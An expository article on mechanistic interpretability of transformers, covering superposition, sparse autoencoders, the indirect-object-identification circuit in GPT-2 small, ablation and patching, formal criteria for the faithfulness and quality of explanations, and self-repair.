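# Verifying mechanistic explanations of transformers, and formal criteria for their quality

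## Transformers, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. Researchers inspect the numbers inside a network, change some of them to see what happens, and try to describe the computation as an algorithm that a person can follow. Each explanation is a claim about which steps the model uses to perform a task and where in the network each step happens. Researchers have no agreed way to show that an explanation is correct, to rank two explanations of the same model, or to combine explanations of parts into an explanation of the whole. Most of the work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

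### The computation inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a higher probability. Training sets the model's parameters, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate results that the model computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change with the input.

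A transformer first converts each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small), and each layer adds something to them twice. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the two updates of layer *k* as

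$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k).$$

Here $H_{k-1}$ holds the vectors of all the tokens as they enter the layer, and $H_k$ holds them as they leave it. (The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most analyses fold into the neighbouring weights.)

The first update, attention, moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 per layer and 144 in all. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position *j* up to and including *i*, then adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the vector at position *i*, where $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*. The attention pattern *A* determines which tokens the head takes information from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it takes and how that information is represented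 in the vector at position *i*.

The second update comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the original vector.

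Since both updates are additions, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed to treat the running vector as a communication channel, the residual stream. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. After *K* layers the stream therefore equals the original token vectors plus everything that the components have added:

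$$H_K = H_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big( \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k) \big).$$

Each head's contribution is a separate term in this sum, so it is reasonable to credit part of an output to a particular head. But the terms are not independent, because what a head in layer 9 adds depends on what the eight earlier layers have added to the stream.

### Features and superposition

The entries of the residual stream cannot be interpreted one at a time, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weight matrices to match, which would change every entry but leave the model's behaviour identical. MLP neurons are more promising, since the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. In image models, researchers have found neurons that detect curves and little else. Neurons this specific seem to be rare in large language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning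 that they respond to several kinds of input that have nothing obvious in common.

Researchers have therefore moved from studying neurons to studying features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. No definition settles every case. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions and used one in which a feature is any property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they conceded that this is slightly circular.

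The same paper offers the best-known account of why neurons are polysemantic. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, by a pigeonhole argument, that features cannot each have their own neuron if there are more features than neurons.

A space can hold more features than it has dimensions, without much confusion between them, if few features are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often present together, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent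 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a measurement along one direction also picks up about 31% (the cosine of 72 degrees) of the value along each neighbour. This is called interference. The two more distant directions each contribute about −81%, and a ReLU removes negative values. If features are rarely active at the same time, interference seldom does much harm, and the network can represent three extra features with a small loss of accuracy. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

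The nonlinear step can greatly improve the recovery of features that share a dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two features in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in both, whereas any linear decoder misses at least half of the variation in each.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they have other possible causes. A network could store its features at right angles to each other and still have polysemantic neurons if the feature directions do not line up with the neuron axes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) also cites a demonstration that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

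### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions that outnumber the dimensions, and only a few are active on any one input, then it may be possible to recover them by training a second network for the purpose. The two most common designs are the sparse autoencoder and the transcoder. Both have the form

$$z = \phi(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

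The encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer vector *z*, and the function $\phi$ sets most entries of *z* to zero. The decoder then adds up the few directions (columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$) whose entries in *z* are nonzero to produce the output $\hat{y}$.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its own input, *h*, which gives a readable description of what an activation vector contains. A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, which gives a readable substitute for that step of the computation. In the standard version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries of *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. Another version keeps only the *k* largest entries, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.

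Each entry of *z* is a candidate feature. An automated procedure usually labels it by summarising the texts that activate it, so a researcher can read an activation vector as a short list of labels instead of hundreds of unlabelled numbers. Ladner and Althoff call both designs interpretable replacement networks. An explanation in terms of these features primarily explains the replacement network.

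*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million candidate features, the model's predictions deteriorated to the level of a model trained with only 10% of the computation. The reconstructions evidently lacked something in the original activations. The missing part does not appear to be pure noise, since much of it can be predicted from the activations themselves.

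### Circuits, ablation and patching

To explain a behaviour, researchers need to know which features and heads are involved and how they connect. They represent the model's computation as a graph in which the nodes are components (heads, MLPs or features) and the edges show where the output of one enters the input of another. A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour.

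The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is accordingly called indirect object identification, or IOI. GPT-2 small is good at it: over 100,000 generated sentences, it gave the correct name a higher score than the other name 99.3% of the time. A simple algorithm would suffice for the task:

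1. Find all the names that have occurred so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out roughly this procedure and, by their measurements, accounts for most of the model's performance on the task. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already appeared. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* ("S" for the subject, John) read that record and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John". The *name mover heads* then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The remaining heads mostly support or duplicate these roles, though a few make the correct answer less likely.

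Evidence for a circuit comes mainly from interventions. The basic intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value to see how the output changes. Researchers can ablate the circuit to test whether the behaviour depends on it, or everything outside the circuit to test whether the circuit alone can produce the behaviour.

The choice of replacement value can distort the result of an ablation. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is arbitrary, and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. Setting the head to zero then disturbs those components for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over a set of reference sentences. The average erases whatever varies across the set, such as which name a head passes on, and keeps whatever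 is constant, such as the fact that it passes on a name at all. The reference set must therefore also be chosen carefully. One name appears twice in every IOI sentence, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information needed for the task, and they averaged over sentences with three different names instead.

Activation patching is the more general operation. The researcher runs the model on an input *x*, but overwrites the activations of some components *S* with values $\tilde{h}_S$, usually recorded while the model processed a different input. The effect is

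$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big),$$

where *f* is the model, the second term is the patched run, and *M* is some measure of the output. For IOI, *M* is usually the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Ablation is then the special case in which $\tilde{h}_S$ is zero or an average. A finer variant, path patching, overwrites what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections alone.

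Sharkey and colleagues illustrate patching with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying a component's activation from the Italian run into the French one shifts the output from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. A patching result always depends on the pair of inputs used, so this test cannot detect information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

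### From parts to a tested explanation

Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual workflow as a cycle of three stages. Researchers first divide the network into parts, such as heads, neurons or sparse autoencoder features (*decomposition*). They then propose a role for each part (*description*) and test the proposal (*validation*). If it fails, they revise either the description or the division into parts.

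For example, Wang and colleagues noticed that the name mover heads attend to names and suspected that they copy whatever they attend to. To check, they took the model's internal vector for a name, passed it through a head's weights as though the head were attending to that name alone, and looked at which tokens the result favoured. For the name mover heads, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that the heads can copy names, but it does not establish that they do so, for the same reason, in every IOI sentence.

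Validation is the stage researchers have most often skimped on. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. They list convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false, and cases in which different methods produced different accounts of the same phenomenon.

Mechanistic explanations are hard to verify partly because there is no known correct answer to check them against. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compared the field's task to a programmer reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. The programmer could in principle check the result against the original source code, but nobody wrote the algorithm inside a language model. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers can inspect every weight and compute every activation exactly, but they have no record of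 the algorithm these implement.

The algorithm a transformer learns may also differ from the one a person would use. A person adding numbers on a clock face would count round and start again at twelve. A small transformer trained on this kind of arithmetic instead learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves. The researchers who trained it worked this out only afterwards.

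Researchers can build networks whose algorithm they already know, either by setting the weights of a tiny network by hand or by compiling a short program into transformer weights. They can then test whether an interpretability method recovers that algorithm. Such tests can expose a bad method, but a method that passes them may still fail on a language model that learned its weights from data. For those models the evidence has to be indirect, and indirect scores can be misleadingly high. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

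## What it means to verify, compare and compose explanations

Scores mislead most easily when researchers have not decided what a score should establish. They may want to *verify* an explanation (show that it is true of the model), *compare* it with its rivals, or *compose* it with explanations of other parts of the network. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers cannot do any of these objectively without a formal framework.

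An explanation can meet one of these demands and fail the others. Barez and colleagues describe a dispute over small networks that learned group operations, a family of tasks that includes clock arithmetic. One team explained the learned algorithm with representation theory, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. All three had evidence, but the field had no agreed way to rank their explanations. Composition can also fail, as Gauderis and colleagues point out, because researchers who divide a network in unhelpful places may describe every part correctly and still learn little about what the network does as a whole.

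Researchers also do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to work around this gap. They estimate whether two models share an interpretation, without having to write that interpretation down.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

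Most attempts at verification measure faithfulness, but researchers use the word for two different properties. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate them. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the model's internal steps. More exactly, an explanation *E* is explanatorily faithful to a model over a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ to the extent that

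$$s_i(x) \approx h_i(x) \quad \text{for every layer } i \text{ and for inputs } x \text{ from } \mathcal{D},$$

where $s_i(x)$ is the intermediate activation that *E* predicts at layer *i* and $h_i(x)$ is the one that the model computes.

Two sorting programs show the difference. Selection sort finds the smallest number that it has not yet placed and swaps it into the next position. Insertion sort takes the next number in the list and slots it into its proper place among the numbers before it. Given the list 4, 3, 1, 2, they proceed as follows:

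| | Selection sort | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 3 1 2 | 4 3 1 2 |
| After pass 1 | 1 3 4 2 | 3 4 1 2 |
| After pass 2 | 1 2 4 3 | 1 3 4 2 |
| After pass 3 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

Suppose a model runs insertion sort and a researcher explains it as selection sort. The explanation has perfect behavioural faithfulness because the two algorithms give the same output for every list. But it is wrong about how the model works, and input-output testing cannot reveal the mistake.

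Comparing intermediate steps reveals that the explanation is wrong only if the researcher picks suitable data. On the sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, neither insertion sort nor selection sort moves anything, so their states match after every pass. Over a distribution of sorted lists, the wrong explanation therefore satisfies the definition of explanatory faithfulness perfectly. The researcher can still distinguish the programs by intervening, for example by overwriting the final 4 with a 0 after the first pass. Insertion sort then ends with 0, 1, 2, 3, while selection sort ends with 1, 0, 2, 3 because it has already fixed the first position and never returns to it.

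Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw related distinctions between kinds of evidence. Finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Showing that a component affects the output does not show what the component does, and knowing what each component does is not enough to establish how they depend on one another. In their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' song at once, but permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit. The immediate disruption occurs partly because silencing the region disturbs other circuits. Ablations in language models are similarly hard to interpret, because later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head.

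Ayonrinde and Jaburi require more than a correlation before calling a pattern of activations a representation of a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information. It must also be possible to make the model misjudge an input by copying in the pattern from another run.

Their definition of explanatory faithfulness compares the explanation with the model layer by layer, but Gauderis and colleagues doubt that layers are the right units. Some circuits span several layers, and a network can often spread one computation over more layers or compress it into fewer. For example, a program that performed two passes of insertion sort in a single step would use the same method as one that performed one pass per step, but it would fail a pass-by-pass comparison.

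The definition also requires a definite target for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this target the *ur-explanation*, an idealised account of the model's behaviour in terms of its learned internal structure, and hold that it is unique. They adapt the scientific realist's argument that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories were not approximately true. Similarly, they argue that if an explanation predicts a network's activations well at every layer, and those activations really are representations, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were far from the truth. This is a reason to take a successful explanation seriously, but it only weakly supports uniqueness, since two incompatible explanations might both predict the activations well.

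### Why neither faithfulness nor simplicity is enough

The most faithful explanation of a network is the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the *straightforward explanation* of an output as the complete record of the calculation that produced it. The record includes the exact value of every intermediate activation and amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. But someone who did not already understand GPT-2 small would still not understand it after reading this record or a full copy of the weights.

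"It predicts the next word" has the opposite defect. It is true of GPT-2 small and anyone can follow it, but it is also true of every other language model. Applied to the sentence about Mary and John, it gives no reason to expect "Mary" rather than "John" or any other word. Gauderis and colleagues give the similar example of describing a component as "a mathematical function".

A usable criterion therefore has to combine faithfulness and simplicity. Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then looking for the simplest explanation that reaches it. The minimum excludes an empty description, and the preference for simplicity excludes a copy of the model's weights whenever a shorter explanation is faithful enough. The minimum has to apply to the internal steps as well as the outputs. Otherwise selection sort would pass as an explanation of insertion sort, because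 both produce the same sorted list.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds coverage as a requirement, meaning that an explanation should hold beyond the examples researchers used to find it. A small circuit may reproduce a model's behaviour on one part of a benchmark and fail on the rest.

### Data, tolerance and audience

The three-step algorithm for indirect object identification shows how much a score depends on choices that researchers make before the test. When they test only which of the two names GPT-2 small gives the higher probability, the algorithm nearly always predicts the model's behaviour. It is much less adequate when they compare probabilities for every possible next token, because it outputs only names and assigns no probability to a word like "the". It makes no prediction for text without names.

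*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) expresses these choices in a formula. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish.) The researcher chooses a distribution $\mu$ over questions about the network, including questions about what would happen under an intervention. The researcher also chooses a set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations and a measure *D* of the gap between two answers. The error of an explanation *e* in $\mathcal{E}$ is then

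$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

where $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question *q* about the network $\mathfrak{C}$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation implies. Common tests are special cases. When researchers test a circuit, for instance, $\mathcal{E}$ contains the subgraphs of the network, the questions concern what happens after they ablate everything outside the circuit, and *D* measures the difference between the two output distributions.

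No choice of $\mu$, $\mathcal{E}$ and *D* suits every purpose, and a researcher could choose them to favour a preferred explanation. Once the researcher has fixed all three, however, the size of the error depends only on the network and the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report their choices and run the same analysis on a suitable control, such as a network with random weights. If the control scores nearly as well, the original score is poor evidence that the explanation describes anything the network has learned.

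The tolerance for error depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and they credit Nora Belrose with the point that someone also has to choose the metric that defines precision. An explanation with no tolerance for error would have to reproduce the model's noise along with its useful structure. Someone who needs guarantees about a safety-critical system may want a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model.

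How simple an explanation is depends on the reader. One sentence is enough to tell a mathematician that a small transformer does clock arithmetic with Fourier transforms, but other readers first need to learn what a Fourier transform is. Most readers also share some limits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, so a correct explanation with hundreds of parts may give nobody any insight.

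A model might rely on concepts that people cannot learn, in which case no explanation of it would be both faithful and understandable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field depends on the opposite conjecture, which they call the *principle of explanatory optimism*, but they offer no argument that it is true. In its weak form, the principle holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems.

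### The Explanatory Virtues Framework

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to compare explanations. In its Explanatory Virtues Framework, an evaluator first checks whether an explanation is valid, meaning that it is mechanistic, and then ranks the valid ones by a list of virtues.

A valid explanation meets four conditions. It is *model-level*, meaning it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software, such as the procedure that picks a word from the network's scores. It is *ontic*, meaning it refers to things that exist in the model. It is *causal-mechanistic*, meaning it traces an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, so a correlation is not enough. It is also *falsifiable*, meaning it makes predictions that a test could refute. The ontic condition is the hardest to check, because researchers have no direct test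 of whether a proposed feature is real.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the virtues as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and they define most of the virtues mathematically. The main ones are below, where $x_T$ is the data available when someone devised the explanation *E*, $x_{T,i}$ is a single observation in that data, and $x_I$ is data that came later.

| Virtue | What it favours | Definition |
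|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fitting the known data | $P(x_T \mid E)$ |
| Precision | Narrow, risky predictions | Expected value of $\log P(x_T \mid E)$ over possible data |
| Co-explanation | Accounting for observations jointly, beyond what *E* implies about each alone | $\log \dfrac{P(x_T \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_{T,i} \mid E)}$ |
| Fruitfulness | Predicting new data | $P(x_I \mid E)$ |
| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates *E* | Number of entities, length in bits, or Kolmogorov complexity |
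| Being hard to vary | Having no parts that one could change freely | *E* is a local maximum of $\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$, where *k* measures complexity |
| Nomologicity | Using general laws of neural networks | No formula |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. They illustrate being hard to vary with an example adapted from the physicist David Deutsch. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter visits the underworld each year. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and the Australian seasons refute it. But one could replace any of the characters and keep the same predictions. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted relative to its orbit, has no parts that can be swapped in this way. The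 formula captures this idea imperfectly, because exchanging one goddess for another changes neither the accuracy nor the complexity of the myth. The myth could therefore still be a local maximum unless ties disqualify it.

The framework handles both degenerate explanations sensibly. The complete record of a calculation is valid, accurate and precise, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi fault it for being complex and unfruitful. They also consider it easy to vary, because slightly changing a single weight rarely affects the model's performance. "It predicts the next word" is not a valid mechanistic explanation because it describes no chain of causes.

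Ayonrinde and Jaburi then grade four methods by how well each takes the virtues into account:

- *Clustering* groups similar inputs or activations and treats each group as one case. It simplifies the model's behaviour and makes testable predictions, but it does not identify causes.
- *Sparse autoencoders* do well on falsifiability and have some co-explanatory power, because one set of features has to serve for many activations. They do less well on being hard to vary. Some features have little effect on the model's output, and researchers can enlarge the set without a clear justification.
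- *Circuits* are causal and falsifiable. However, researchers usually study them one at a time, and they give no special credit to explanations of two related tasks that share components. Few general laws predict which circuits a network will contain.
- *Compact proofs*, which use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, receive the most favourable assessment, since they reward accuracy and simplicity directly. Nobody yet knows how to scale them to much larger models and still obtain informative bounds.

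These grades are informed opinions, reached by applying a three-level rubric to each method as a whole rather than by computing the formulas for particular explanations. Jaburi has also worked on compact proofs. The criticism of circuits is still persuasive, and it is directly relevant to composition because a collection of separately tested circuits does not explain how they work together, even if each one is correct.

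### Which virtues researchers can measure

Accuracy and fruitfulness are the easiest virtues to measure, provided the explanation assigns probabilities to observations. A circuit can do this because researchers can run it and record its outputs. A verbal account of what an attention head does cannot do this until someone turns it into definite predictions. Measuring fruitfulness also requires data that researchers did not use to devise the explanation, ideally including cases chosen to try to refute it.

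Different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. Counting entities is easy once people agree on what an entity is, but an elaborate component then counts the same as a trivial one. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, avoids this problem, but no algorithm can compute it in general. Length in bits is more practical, although it depends on the encoding and on what the reader already knows. The same problems affect measuring how hard an explanation is to vary, because the definition includes a measure of complexity. Whether an explanation appeals to general laws is a matter of judgement, and so is how much weight to give each virtue when they conflict.

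Barez and colleagues describe such proposals as "largely conceptual" and offer a more practical list of five dimensions. Three concern how well an explanation identifies the responsible components: whether its importance scores match the measured effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the components account for, and whether they are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour and specific to it. The other two are stability and human interpretability. Researchers can measure stability by repeating an analysis with different random seeds and averaging the similarity of the results across all pairs of runs. They can measure human interpretability by comparing how often people correctly predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation.

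These metrics are easier to apply than the formulas for the virtues, but they also require judgement. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics might work equally well, that the threshold for success may lack a theoretical basis, and that studies with human participants are slow and expensive. They also leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth. Even better measurement might not settle every comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of two equally simple explanations that are mirror images of each other, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally.

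## Testing a circuit by removing the rest of the model

If a circuit produces a behaviour, the behaviour should survive when the rest of the model stops contributing to it. Researchers test this in four steps:

1. Choose the circuit *C*, a set of components or connections in the model *M*.
2. Run the model on prompts from the task, replacing the activations of everything outside *C* with uninformative values.
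3. Measure the output, usually as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.
4. Compare the result with the same measurement on the intact model.

A high score shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour without the normal contribution of the ablated parts. The test compares outputs, so it measures behavioural faithfulness. It does not check the roles that researchers assign to the circuit's components.

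### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in 2022 with their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. They defined three criteria using $F(C)$, the average logit difference between the two names when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated.

*Faithfulness* requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. The intact model had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit fell 0.46 short. The circuit therefore reached 87% of the model's performance with 1.1% of its attention heads, counting each head separately at each token position. However, Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left every MLP intact. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

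*Completeness* requires the circuit to include everything the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits and answers correctly if either one works. One sub-circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. The omission becomes visible when a researcher removes the same components from both the circuit and the model. If the proposed circuit loses its only sub-circuit, it fails, while the model carries on with the other. Wang and colleagues therefore required

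$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every subset *K* of the circuit. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they tested a sample. The gap was small when they chose *K* at random or removed a whole class of heads, such as the name movers. When they searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

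*Minimality* requires that for every component *v* in the circuit, there is some set *K* of other components such that removing *v* after removing *K* noticeably changes the circuit's performance. Every head in the IOI circuit met this criterion, but for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* describes statistical tests of six circuits from the literature. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections hardly affected how well the circuit approximated the model.

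Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit, without the heads that duplicate the name movers or oppose them. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so there was no reason to prefer the full circuit on faithfulness alone. The simpler circuit was less complete when tested with random removals, although the worst-case search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

Arcuschin and a co-author showed in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that the formal definitions have some odd consequences. Removing components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one, and a circuit can meet all three criteria while containing a smaller circuit that also meets them.

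Many later studies use a normalised score,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where *m* is the chosen measure of the output and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the intact one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) combines this with a simpler test of completeness, which ablates the circuit itself and checks that the behaviour disappears. This is much cheaper than searching through subsets, and it would still reveal a missing duplicate sub-circuit, but it tries only one of the possible removals.

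### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues came to the problem of completeness when they ablated all the name mover heads at once and found, surprisingly, that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the correct name to the output, so Wang and colleagues added eight of them to the circuit as *backup name movers*.

Self-repair occurs when later parts of a model compensate for an ablated component. The measured drop in performance then equals the component's own contribution minus whatever later components add in response, so a researcher can wrongly conclude that an important head hardly matters. Methods that test components one at a time are especially vulnerable, since the main head and its backup may both appear unnecessary.

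*Copy Suppression* (2023) measures how much of the repair each later component accounts for. If a component contributes $x_c$ to the logit difference before the ablation and $y_c$ afterwards, its share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

with the sum taken over all the later components. After an ablation of the IOI name movers, two heads accounted for 39% of the repair. Neither is a backup in the ordinary sense. Both normally push down the logit of a name that earlier heads have already favoured. Without the name movers there is less to push down, so these heads do less harm to the correct answer.

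Self-repair also occurs outside this task. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using text from the full training distribution. The models usually restored only part of a head's direct effect. The amount restored varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so multiplying by a constant cannot correct for self-repair.

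Rushing and Nanda identified two contributing mechanisms. One is the final layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, the normalisation enlarges what remains. The other is small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it once the head is removed.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for the backups of a known main circuit by removing that circuit, then ranking the other heads by the effect of ablating them. On the IOI task, this method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 at identifying backup heads, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model scored between 0.60 and 0.75.

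*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that one rule underlies these varied cases. It proposes that compensation is a coefficient present in the model before any ablation, and that different kinds of ablation apply the same intervention at different strengths. The evidence comes from four instruction-tuned models and the IOI circuit. If this is right, the amount of self-repair that researchers observe depends partly on the replacement value they choose.

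### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The replacement value is one of several decisions behind any faithfulness score. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, individual neurons, or sparse features |
| Component type | Whole nodes, single edges between nodes, or complete paths from input to output |
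| Replacement value | Zero, an average, a value from another prompt, or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only particular ones |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or restore normal activations in a run on an altered prompt |
| Set | Ablate the circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

A small example shows why the replacement value matters. Suppose the logit difference is $\max(0,\, a + b - 6)$, where *a* is the output of component A and *b* is the output of component B. The proposed circuit contains only A. On the prompt being tested, *a* is 4 and *b* is 5, so the intact model has a logit difference of 3. Over the reference prompts, *b* is 1 half of the time and 5 the other half. There are three common ways to ablate B:

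| Ablation of B | Value of *b* | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mean | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Resample (copy *b* from a random reference prompt) | 1 or 5 | 0 or 3, on average 1.5 | 50% |

Zero ablation removes the baseline that B always supplies, which is enough to make the output zero. Mean ablation preserves the baseline but sets *b* to 3, a value that B never takes. Resampling uses only values that B actually takes, though a single draw can give a score of either 0% or 100%. If the output were simply $a + b - 6$, mean ablation and resampling would agree on average. The nonlinear step makes them differ here, and real transformers contain many such steps.

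Miller and colleagues found similar disagreements when they retested the IOI circuit. The original 87% came from mean ablation of nodes at specific token positions. Replacing mean ablation with resampling lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it sharply. Their blog post, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, reports an average close to 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit gave the correct name a larger advantage than the whole model did. This result is awkward because edge ablation at specific positions is the closest match to the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions.

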